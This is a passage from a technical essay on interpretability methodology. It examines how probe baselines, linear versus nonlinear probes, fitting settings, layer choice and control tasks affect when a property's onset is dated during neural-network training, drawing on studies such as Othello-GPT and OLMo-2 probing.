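A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs allow, and 1 means it extracts everything the input determines about T. For classification, Garg uses accuracy in place of R². Researchers usually have to estimate the floor and ceiling by fitting predictors to O and I. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

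Garg tested the idea on small transformers trained to carry out meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Each study i reports an effect xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effects also vary between studies with variance τ², which the network has to infer from the scatter of the reported effects. An optimal estimate gives each study the weight 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the reported effects.

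Garg then gave the largest network data in which sampling noise was much more important than it had been in training:

| | Data like the training data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's raw score fell from 0.63 to 0.31 on the noisier studies, but the highest achievable score also fell, from 0.81 to 0.38, because noisier studies contain less information about τ². The probe recovered about the same share of what could be inferred (78% and 82%), so the lower raw score does not show that the representation deteriorated. The networks did get worse at their actual task, with prediction errors rising from within 3% of the lowest achievable to more than twice the lowest achievable. The normalised score suggests that the cause was something other than how the networks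 represent τ².

This experiment kept the network fixed and varied the data. A study of checkpoints usually keeps the test data fixed, so the floor and ceiling are constant, and normalising rescales the curve without changing its shape. Normalising still matters for choosing a threshold, and especially for comparing properties. With a ceiling of 1, halfway between the floor and ceiling is an accuracy of 0.75 for a property with a floor of 0.50, but 0.93 for one with a floor of 0.86.

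Baselines from the input alone can be surprisingly high. Garg computed them for several published probes of language models. Predicting the coordinates of places around the world from two- to four-letter fragments of their names gave an R² of 0.61. This is higher than the 0.45 that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports for Pythia-160M's trained embeddings, although Garg's predictors included nonlinear ones. For places within New York City, the letter fragments gave 0.33 and the published probes of two sizes of Llama-2 gave 0.22 and 0.36, so those probes cannot show that the models have a map of the city.

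A probe that scores no higher than the floor may still be reading something the model has computed, but its score isn't evidence of that. The floor depends on what counts as a simple input. Garg recommends deciding this before looking at the probe's scores and, if there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors computed from increasingly rich descriptions of the input.

### Onsets that follow the words

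Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B shows how closely onsets can follow baseline accuracy. Onset is the point in training when probe accuracy, averaged over all layers, reaches 0.70. Probes had to distinguish the two sentences in each pair, across four sets of pairs, and a baseline classifier did the same task using weighted word counts.

| Dataset | Example of a contrast | Words alone | Onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
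|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed the woman" / "greeted the woman" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Morality in context | lying to "protect" / lying to "humiliate" | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | "handed the finished report" / "handed finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

The onsets come in the order moral words, sentiment, morality in context and syntax, which is exactly the order of the word-only scores. Two random orderings of four items would agree one time in 24, so the match could be a coincidence. But it has an obvious explanation: the more a dataset's labels depend on individual words, the less the network has to learn before a probe reaches 0.70. The onsets could also reflect the order in which the model learns these things, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts that onset times alone cannot separate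 the two explanations.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the model learned something about morality in context. That dataset contains four kinds of pairs, which differ in the motive for an act, its target, its consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. In the fully trained model, the probe's accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the word-count classifier.

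Transfer accuracy rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then levelled off near 0.82 by step 9,000. It passed 0.70 by step 3,000, so the harder test gives an earlier onset than the original one of step 5,000. This may be because the original onset is an average over all 16 layers, while the information is concentrated in layers 8 to 10.

### One curve, three dates

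The accuracies for the dataset of moral words show how much the baseline matters:

| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.586 | 0.731 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.953 |

Let the onset be the first of these steps at which the accuracy is at least 0.05 above the baseline and stays there.

| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Threshold | Onset |
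|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| The untrained network | 0.586 | 0.636 | 1,000 |
| Words alone | 0.86 | 0.91 | 4,000 |

The first date shows only that random activations preserve some information about the words. The second shows that training had made the moral and neutral sentences easier to separate by step 1,000. By step 4,000 the probe clearly beats a word-count classifier, but the model may still not be combining words into a moral judgement. The sentences in a pair differ by a single word, and the trained network may simply have learned that "betrayed" resembles other words in the probe's training data, a similarity that a word-count classifier can't use.

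Using the word-only baseline would also bring the onsets for the four datasets closer together, and might even change their order. The syntax probe would need an accuracy of only 0.64 to mark an onset, which it reaches by step 6,000 at the latest and probably earlier. The probe for moral words would need 0.91, which it reaches sometime after step 1,000.

The gap between the second and third baselines is odd, because an untrained network's activations, averaged over a sentence, should still contain the sentence's words, much as the sum of random embeddings contains the moves of an Othello game. A well-fitted linear probe at step 0 should then do almost as well as the word counts. The probe scored 0.586 instead of 0.86, perhaps because 50 passes through a few hundred sentences were not enough to find the right weights. If so, the step-0 baseline depends on the fitting procedure as well as on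 the network, and a longer fit would move the second date.

### After the accuracy levels off

Between steps 4,000 and 36,000 the accuracy for moral words rises by only 0.01, so the curve gives almost no information about changes in that period. Reblitz-Richardson proposed a second measure, fragility, to fill the gap. It takes the probe fitted at each layer, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the test activations, and records the critical noise:

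σ* = the smallest σ at which the probe's accuracy falls below 0.6

The noise levels tested were 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. A low critical noise means the representation is fragile. A representation can be robust because it separates the two classes by a wide margin or because many directions in the activations carry the same distinction, and critical noise does not show which.

For moral words, the average critical noise rose from 0.5 at step 0 to 18.3 at step 4,000. Part of this rise comes from how the measure is defined, because a probe that scores below 0.6 without noise gets the lowest possible value. The critical noise then stayed near 18 until step 10,000 and fell to 4.7 by step 36,000, while accuracy hardly changed. Late layers tolerated far more noise than early ones, about 15 times as much at step 10,000.

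Most of this reflected the size of the activations. If a layer multiplies all its activations by 8, a probe can divide its weights by 8 and make the same predictions, but it takes 8 times as much noise to disturb them. In OLMo-2 1B, activations in the late layers are about 8 times as large as in the early ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to the same typical size at every layer and checkpoint and refitted the probes, it took only about twice as much noise to disturb predictions from late layers as from early ones. The average critical noise then went from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000, so the new measure was almost as flat as accuracy.

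Reblitz-Richardson still recommends the uncorrected measure for comparisons within one layer, including between checkpoints, arguing that the scale is fixed there. This seems to rely too much on the uncorrected measure, because rescaling removed a trend over time, which suggests that the activations within each layer also changed size during training.

The best case for fragility comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on text by Darwin, or on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". The probes' final accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 for every copy, but the copy trained on repeated statements was more fragile than the others. Correcting for the size of the activations removed about two-thirds of the difference. The remaining difference from the copy trained on fables had a 95% confidence interval of 0.01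 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

### When training removes random features

Training can remove information that a probe could read at step 0, or make it harder to extract. For example, probes recovered less about neighbouring words from Zhang and Bowman's trained LSTMs than from the untrained one. Subtracting the step-0 score from later scores assumes instead that the original information is still there, with learned structure added on top.

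In the earlier example of comparing two numbers, a probe scores 0.86 at step 0 by learning a value for each number. By step 1,000, the network might keep a less clear record of the exact numbers, so that this method alone would give 0.70. If the network had also begun to compute which number is greater, and a probe could read the result with an accuracy of 0.86, the gain over step 0 would be zero. He and colleagues' rule would then find no onset, even though the network had learned the task. If the old information disappeared before the new computation formed, the curve would dip and then recover, and the rule would date the onset too late.

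Subtracting the baseline can also overstate what the network has learned. Training may make the exact numbers easier to read, so the probe compares them more accurately and its score rises even if the network doesn't compare them. Equal gains in accuracy also don't mean equal amounts of learning. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 0.86 to 0.91 removes more than a third.

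The simplest remedy is to design the test so that a probe on the untrained network fails, because training then has little to destroy. Zhang and Bowman did this by reducing the number of labelled examples, and Reblitz-Richardson by keeping the contrasting words out of the fitting data. He et al. kept all prompts with the same noun together, and their probes for simple verb agreement started at 0.45 in Pythia-1B and 0.60 in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512 they had reached 0.97 and 0.93, a rise that would be hard to attribute to random features.

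For tasks that don't allow this, one could adapt conditional probing, which Garg compares with the normalised score. It fits one probe to the baseline inputs alone and another to the baseline inputs and the activations together, and measures the difference. If the step-0 activations serve as the baseline, both probes have access to the original random features, so the loss of those features during training cannot hide what the network has learned. However, the second probe has twice as many inputs and needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting, so Billa's 160 examples per task would probably be too few.

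## Linear and nonlinear probes give different dates

The date a probe gives for a property's onset also depends on which functions the probe can compute. A nonlinear probe can combine facts that the network stores separately, so it may predict a property before the network has computed it. A linear probe is much less able to do this, but it can miss a property that the network has computed and stored in a different form from the researcher's labels.

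### A product of two signs

Suppose that a network's activations always contain two independent signs, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The researcher wants to know when the network computes their product, ab, which is +1 if the signs match. Training slowly adds a third coordinate,

z = s·ab + noise

where the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the signal-to-noise ratio s grows from 0 to 2.

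A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can compute ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) without using z. This sum is 2 if the signs match and 0 if they differ, so the probe is always right, even at step 0.

As in the earlier example with two random bits, a and b don't help a linear probe fitted by logistic regression, so it predicts +1 exactly when z is positive. This is correct with probability Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

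| Signal-to-noise ratio s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| Nonlinear probe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested the case without z. They randomly mapped a and b into 64 dimensions and trained probes to predict whether a and b had the same sign. A linear probe scored 50.1%, and a quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates, scored 100%.

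The nonlinear curve shows when both signs became readable, which was before training began. It would look the same if the network never computed the product. The linear curve shows when a weighted sum of the activations recovers the product with a given accuracy. That is closer to what the researcher wants to know, but it isn't when the network began to compute the product. For example, if s grows steadily and reaches 2 at step 10,000, the onset is near step 1,300 with a 60% accuracy threshold and near step 6,400 with a 90% threshold, although the network strengthened the signal at the same rate throughout.

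The linear curve can also be wrong in either direction. It would rise if training only removed noise from z, without changing how the network computes the product. It would stay at 50% if a later layer multiplied a and b, as the nonlinear probe does, even if the network's output already depended on the product.

### The board in black and white

In Othello-GPT, the linear probe was the one that hid the representation. Li and colleagues fitted both types of probe to the trained network and to an untrained copy, with the labels black, white and empty. These are their error rates, in percent, after five of the eight layers:

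| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear, trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear, untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Nonlinear, trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Each error rate had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points across 100 random seeds, so the differences are not noise.

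On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe was only slightly better than the linear one. A probe with one hidden layer apparently couldn't learn to work out the colours from a record of the moves. Training the network reduced the nonlinear probe's lowest error rate by about 24 percentage points, but the linear probe's by only 6.

Much of the linear probe's accuracy comes from empty squares, which made up 53% of the squares in these positions. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned disc colours at random would have an error rate of 23.5%. The best linear probe on the trained network had an error rate of 20.4%, only slightly lower.

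### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probe failed because of the labels. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then given by the product mp, which is +1 for black and −1 for white.

Othello-GPT represents m in a linearly readable form, and p normally follows from the number of moves so far. A nonlinear probe can multiply m and p, which a linear probe can't do. Nanda and colleagues found that the best linear probe for black and white reached 75.0% accuracy, while the best nonlinear one reached 98.7%. The best linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network computes the board in terms of "mine"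 and "yours".

Separate linear probes for Black's and White's turns should also have worked, since p is constant within each group, so "black" means "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. A researcher who pooled all the turns, as Li and colleagues did, would have had no reason to suspect that pooling mattered.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes on chess-playing language models also succeeded when pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours" and failed when they were labeled white and black. These models read games one character at a time, and some characters carry little information about the board, so the paper probes only at the full stops in the game record. Probes at other characters could presumably start to succeed later in training, or never succeed.

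### Below the floor

Garg compared Othello probes with a baseline that does not account for flips. The baseline predictors used whether anyone had played on a square, which player had and how long ago, along with a few simpler facts. They did not simulate the rest of the game, so anything a probe decodes beyond this baseline should reflect the effect of flips.

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share of headroom | Nonlinear probe | Share of headroom |
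|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | −30% | 0.892 | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 92% | 0.985 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white scored below the floor set by a nonlinear predictor given only who played where, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network computes flips. Even a linear predictor scored 0.76 from the same information. With the other labels, a linear probe on the same network recovered almost everything that flips add to that information.

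Garg also computed floors from fewer facts. The floor was 0.62 using only the move number and the square's position, and 0.66 with recent moves added. Measured from the 0.62 floor, the linear black-and-white probe seems to recover a third of the headroom. A rough rule for guessing flips would raise the floor above 0.80 and reduce every recovered share.

### What the Othello results imply for an onset

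None of these three studies probed Othello-GPT partway through training, so they show only where the curves would end and, in some cases, start. The linear black-and-white curve would rise from about 0.73 to 0.80. It would cross a threshold of 0.75 at some point during this shallow rise, but it would never reach 0.90, so that threshold would give no date.

The nonlinear curve for black and white would rise from 0.75 to 0.98, and the linear curve for "mine" and "yours" would end at 0.996. Both would pass 0.90, but we can't tell from the final scores which would pass it first. The nonlinear probe might reach 0.90 earlier if it can finish a computation that the network has only partly learned. It might reach it later because it has to learn from examples how to multiply ownership by turn.

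The start of the "mine" and "yours" curve is also uncertain. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34 to 37% for linear probes on an untrained network. Always choosing the most common state for each square and move gave 61.8%, and a linear probe should at least recognise many of the empty squares, so the low score is probably due to a poor fit. Using it as the step-0 score would produce a large jump at the next checkpoint, partly because of the fitting procedure.

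Scoring only the occupied squares would help, because the empty ones are easy to recognise from the start. Garg's floor for black and white falls from 0.80 to 0.64 on occupied squares, which leaves more room for a curve to rise.

### Both probe types during training

Researchers have compared linear and nonlinear probes over a whole training run for other networks. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a transformer to write short programs that steer a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each task gave five examples of a starting grid and the resulting final grid. Every 4,000 steps, or about 5% of the run, they had the model write programs and fitted probes to its activations to predict the robot's direction, its position and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The training text never showed these states between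 the starting and final grids.

By the end of training, the combined accuracy (the geometric mean over the three properties) was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3% for one with two. All three curves reached their lowest point between 50 and 75% of the way through training and then rose steadily, while the share of correct programs went from 25% to over 90%. The three probes therefore place the rise in accuracy in the same period. If onset were defined as reaching 70% accuracy, though, the two nonlinear probes would give a date and the linear probe would not, because it never reached 70%.

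An onset rule could also have picked a much earlier date. In the first half of training the model wrote few distinct programs, and at one point it wrote the same nine commands for every task. The robot's state was then easy to predict, and the probes' scores were erratic and sometimes high. The probing task varied in difficulty from checkpoint to checkpoint because Jin and Rinard took the probes' data from the model's own programs.

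The choice of probe mattered most for the robot's direction. After the first command, the linear probe predicted direction with 47% accuracy and the probe with two hidden layers with 89%. For position, the figures were 85% and 93%. The gap for direction may arise as in the example of the two signs, because the direction after a turn depends on the combination of the starting direction and the turn. Someone who used only linear probes might conclude that the model learned about position long before direction.

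Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, compared quadratic and linear probes on image classifiers before and during training. They replaced some of the training labels with random ones, then fitted the probes to these corrupted labels and scored them on correct ones. At epoch 0, the networks' accuracy was at chance, but the quadratic probes' accuracy was already clearly above it. In the first layer of ResNet-18, the quadratic probe's accuracy hardly changed during training.

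The quadratic probe did better in the best layers of ResNet-18, but in the network's later layers, with many corrupted labels, the linear probe did better later in training. The two probes' performance curves can apparently cross, in which case the order of their onsets depends on the threshold. The quadratic probe finds a subspace for each class and picks the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the activations, so it isn't simply a more general version of the linear probe and can do worse.

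### The case for linear probes

A linear probe's computation resembles one that the rest of the network can do in a single step. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) argues that if a linear decoder can recover a property from a group of neurons in the brain, a single neuron that receives signals from enough of them could too. Attention heads and feed-forward layers in a transformer also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a linearly readable property is available to the next layer without further computation, whether or not the layer uses it.

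Researchers can also use linear probes to trace a rise in accuracy to its source, because a linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from all the components that have added to the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to find where the fully trained Othello-GPT computes which squares are empty. Accuracy was 76.8% before the first layer's attention and 98.9% immediately after it. Repeating this analysis at each checkpoint could show which component's contribution had grown.

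Even a linear probe may not give a useful date. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which covers 61 checkpoints of a language model, the median accuracy of linear probes on the residual stream rose from 0.653 before training to 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. Nearly all the change happened between two consecutive checkpoints.

Whether a property is linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, which might be more natural than the distance itself for computing gravity. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe for the squared distance has an R² of 1, but a linear probe for the distance can't exceed 0.94. With an R² threshold of 0.95, the researcher would get a date for the squared distance but never for the distance.

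### The case for nonlinear probes

With a nonlinear probe, the researcher doesn't have to guess how the network stores a property. Li and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe with the wrong labels and still found the Othello board, which a linear probe would have missed. Their probe also scored poorly on the untrained network, so it probably hadn't worked out the board by itself.

Most layers of a transformer feed into later nonlinear layers. If the activations contain a and b, the next feed-forward layer can compute their product, so a linear probe may understate what the network can do with the information.

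Jin and Rinard argue that researchers can use stronger probes safely if they measure how much the probe itself computes. They changed the meaning of the robot's commands, for instance by swapping left and right turns, and fitted new probes to the same activations to predict where the robot would now end up. If the activations only recorded the commands, probes should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones. At the end of training, swapping the turns lowered the linear probe's score by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the probe with one hidden layer and 1.7 for the probe with two. The small drop for the strongest probe suggests that it could do much of the interpretation of the commands itself. In the first half of training, the nonlinear probes did about equally well with both sets of meanings, so their early high scores were not evidence that the model had learned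 what the commands mean.

A more flexible probe doesn't always score higher. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for spatial relations. In the early layers, a nonlinear probe raised the score to as much as 0.214 on the paper's scale. The same type of probe scored 0.218 when given only a list of the caption's words, so the words alone could explain the gain in those layers. A linear probe on the same list scored 0.359.

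### Affine invariance

Lee and Kondor derive a set of acceptable probes from a symmetry of the network's last layer. Let h(x) be the final hidden state for input x, and let U be the readout matrix. Suppose a second model has hidden states h′(x) and a readout U′ but gives the same scores for every input:

U′h′(x) = Uh(x)

If the columns of U′ are linearly independent, U′ has a left inverse L, and multiplying both sides by it gives

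h′(x) = LU h(x)

Under mild further conditions the matrix LU is invertible, so the two models' hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map. If the readout has a bias, they can also differ by a constant shift, which makes the map affine. The choice between these coordinates does not affect the output, so Lee and Kondor argue that for every probe on h, a family of probes should contain a probe on h′ that gives the same answers.

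They add a second condition, that the probe be shallow, meaning that the probe family is a finite-dimensional linear space. They then prove that only polynomials up to a fixed degree satisfy both conditions. Linear probes (with a bias) are degree 1 and quadratic probes are degree 2.

This argument supports linear probes as the simplest useful choice, but it doesn't rule out higher degrees. It also doesn't show that the nonlinear probe for Othello depends on the choice of coordinates, because a small neural network can absorb a linear map into its first layer, and a shift too if that layer has biases. Such a network does fail the second condition, since the sum of two networks with 100 hidden units each generally needs 200. Someone who defines "shallow" differently can therefore accept both linear and nonlinear probes.

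The argument also covers less than the usual dating protocol does. It holds exactly only for the final layer, and Lee and Kondor say middle layers may have different symmetries. Two checkpoints also normally give different outputs, so the theorem doesn't imply that their hidden states differ by an affine map.

Raising a probe's degree adds coefficients, which can lead to overfitting. On 512 coordinates, a linear probe with a single output has 513 coefficients, while a full quadratic has 131,841. Lee and Kondor tested a smaller alternative, a product of two linear functions plus a linear term, on whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They fitted linear probes to each word, then combined the probes' scores. For Pythia-410M, the AUROC (the chance of ranking a random matching pair above a random mismatched one) was 0.755 for the linear combination, 0.872 for the full quadratic and 0.955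 for the single product. The full quadratic had overfitted, since it scored at least 0.995 on its own training data. With a threshold of 0.90, only the single product could give an onset, even though the full quadratic can represent every function that the single product can.

### The same settings at every checkpoint

Researchers usually keep the probe's settings constant so that only the network changes. Reblitz-Richardson, for example, used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 for 50 passes through the data, with no penalty on large weights, for every dataset. But activations change in size during training, so settings that work well at one checkpoint can work badly at another.

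Take a target y with a variance of 1 and a single activation h = cy, which contains y perfectly at any scale c. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimises the average of (y − wh)² plus a penalty λw². The solution is w = c/(c² + λ), so the prediction is ky, with k = c²/(c² + λ), and R² = 1 − (1 − k)². With λ = 1:

| Size of the activation, c | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

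The curve would show an onset even if training had only made the activations larger. Shrinking the weights can change the predicted class when a classifier has many inputs, though not when it has only one, because the penalty makes the probe rely more on directions with large activations.

A fixed learning rate can have a similar effect even without a penalty, because small activations need large weights and training may end before the probe reaches them. Rescaling the activations at every checkpoint, or tuning the settings on separate data each time, reduces the problem. Jin and Rinard's nonlinear probes used batch normalisation, which rescaled their hidden units, but their linear probe did not, so changes of scale may have affected the two types differently.

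### Few examples and many dimensions

A linear probe on 512 coordinates can perfectly fit almost any labels on 160 examples, so only its held-out accuracy is informative. But held-out accuracy suffers when there are few examples, because the probe gives small random weights to coordinates unrelated to the label.

To see how much this matters, return to the product of signs and add enough pure noise coordinates, each with a variance of 1, to make 512 in total. Let a simple linear probe weight each coordinate by its average product with the label over N examples. Its accuracy on new examples is approximately

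Φ(s² / √(s² + 512/N))

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited examples | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 4,700 examples | 66% | 83% | 98% |
| 160 examples | 55% | 69% | 93% |

If s again reaches 2 at step 10,000, the onset at 80% accuracy moves from about step 4,200 with unlimited examples to step 6,900 with 160. Better fitting methods would reduce the delay but not remove it.

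A shortage of examples can delay the onset measured with a nonlinear probe while hardly affecting the onset measured with a linear one. Garg had about 4,700 positions for each square, fewer than Li and colleagues. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached only 0.892, compared with 0.983 in Li and colleagues' study, and Garg treats the lower score as a lower bound. The same amount of data was enough to reach 0.985 for "mine" and "yours", where the probe has no product to learn.

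### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best. If they choose the layer by its score on the test data, the reported accuracy is too high, because that layer scored best partly by chance. Billa's test sets contained 40 examples. At that size, a probe that has learned nothing has an expected accuracy of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The best of 16 such probes would average 0.64 if their errors were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is smaller. Still, choosing the best layer again at every checkpoint can make the onset earlier than it would be for any single layer, but never later.

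Garg avoided this by choosing the layer on a separate set of games and using the test games only once. Garg chose layer 5 for black and white and layer 6 for "mine" and "yours". *From States to Dynamics* (2026) also chose layer 5 of Othello-GPT because probe accuracy is high there. The choice of layer makes little difference for the finished network, since Nanda and colleagues' linear probes scored between 99.0 and 99.6% in the last four layers they tested.

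The choice of layer might matter more early in training, when the board could be readable in only one or two layers. A curve that follows the best layer at each checkpoint may also switch between representations without the plot showing it. Keeping the layer fixed prevents this, but if the computation moves to an earlier or later layer during training, the fixed-layer curve can rise or fall for that reason alone. Plotting every layer separately, with the same test games throughout, shows such a move.

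## Control tasks and description length at each checkpoint

Baselines from untrained networks and the input show how well a probe can do without the computation being studied. Researchers can also keep the activations and change the labels to see what the probe learns when the network can't have computed the answer.

### A random label for each word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used this approach to measure how much a probe can memorise. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is given one tag, drawn at random with about the same frequencies as the real tags, and keeps that tag wherever it occurs. For example, "the" might always be tagged as a plural noun and "ran" as a comma. Because the tags are random, a network wouldn't be expected to compute them, so a probe can succeed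 only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the fitting data, so what the probe has memorised still works on held-out sentences.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
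|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one memorises far more. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during fitting and was the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't help. With it, the large probe's accuracy on the random tags rose to 93.4%.

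Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but it may not have done so. Pimentel and colleagues object that the real and control tasks are too different to compare. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution to the control task is pure memorisation.

A control task uses random labels, so it also can't measure how well a word's identity predicts the real label. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed Pythia-410M for whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and tied the control labels to the last word before the verb. Guessing whichever real label was more common for that word was right 84.7% of the time. Researchers therefore still need a baseline that predicts the real label from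 the input.

### Shuffled labels

Some researchers also use the term "control task" for shuffling labels across individual examples, but this tests something else. If every occurrence of "ran" gets its own random label, nothing a probe memorises carries over to new sentences, so any probe, however powerful, should score at chance on held-out data. A score clearly above chance suggests that test examples have leaked into the fitting data, and the spread of scores over many shuffles shows how noisy the fit is.

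*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a control of this type, in which each sequence received the complete list of labels from another sequence. On a task about parity (whether a count is odd or even), the control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, and the real ones scored at least 0.9997. These scores make leakage unlikely, but they don't show that the probes were too weak to memorise, because probes that could memorise a great deal would also have scored 0.5.

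In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) seem to conflate the two controls. They probed a robot-control model for how much of a task remained, then shuffled all the labels and fitted probes of increasing size. Even the large probes did much better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, and they took this as evidence that the signal was a property of the layer. If they scored the probes on held-out data, as their definition of decodability requires, this gap would be large for any probe that can learn the true labels, so it wouldn't measure the probe's contribution.

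Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run, called patching, will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might be using only the position. One control gives each position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so the control probe can still use the position but nothing else about the state. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For an Othello probe, one could similarly shuffle the boards among games at the same move number, which preserves how full the board is.

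### Rerunning the control at every checkpoint

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, so measuring it once and subtracting it from the whole curve can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, and questions the assumption that such a score comes only from the probe. The network doesn't contain the random tags, but it contains the word identities that a probe needs to look them up, and training can make those identities easier or harder to read.

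Hewitt and Liang's comparison of three sets of activations shows how much this can matter. The untrained network in the first row has random recurrent layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and all the probes are linear:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
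| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe's accuracy on the real tags is only 0.3 points higher on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained layers, but its accuracy on random tags is 10.5 points lower, which makes its selectivity 10.8 points higher. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relies less on word identity in the second layer and must therefore use something that the network learned.

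The same thing could happen over the course of training. In this invented example, the network first makes the current word easier to identify and later replaces some of that information with predictions about the next word:

| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Control task | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
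| Selectivity | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Real task minus step-0 control | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.25, subtracting the step-0 control gives an onset at step 1,000, while rerunning the control at each checkpoint gives step 16,000. The later onset isn't necessarily the better estimate, because accuracy on the real task didn't change between steps 4,000 and 16,000. Selectivity crossed the threshold only because words became harder to identify. The network may have learned more about syntax in that period, or its representations may just have lost information about word identity. A plot of selectivity alone wouldn't show which accuracy changed, so both accuracy curves should appear alongside it.

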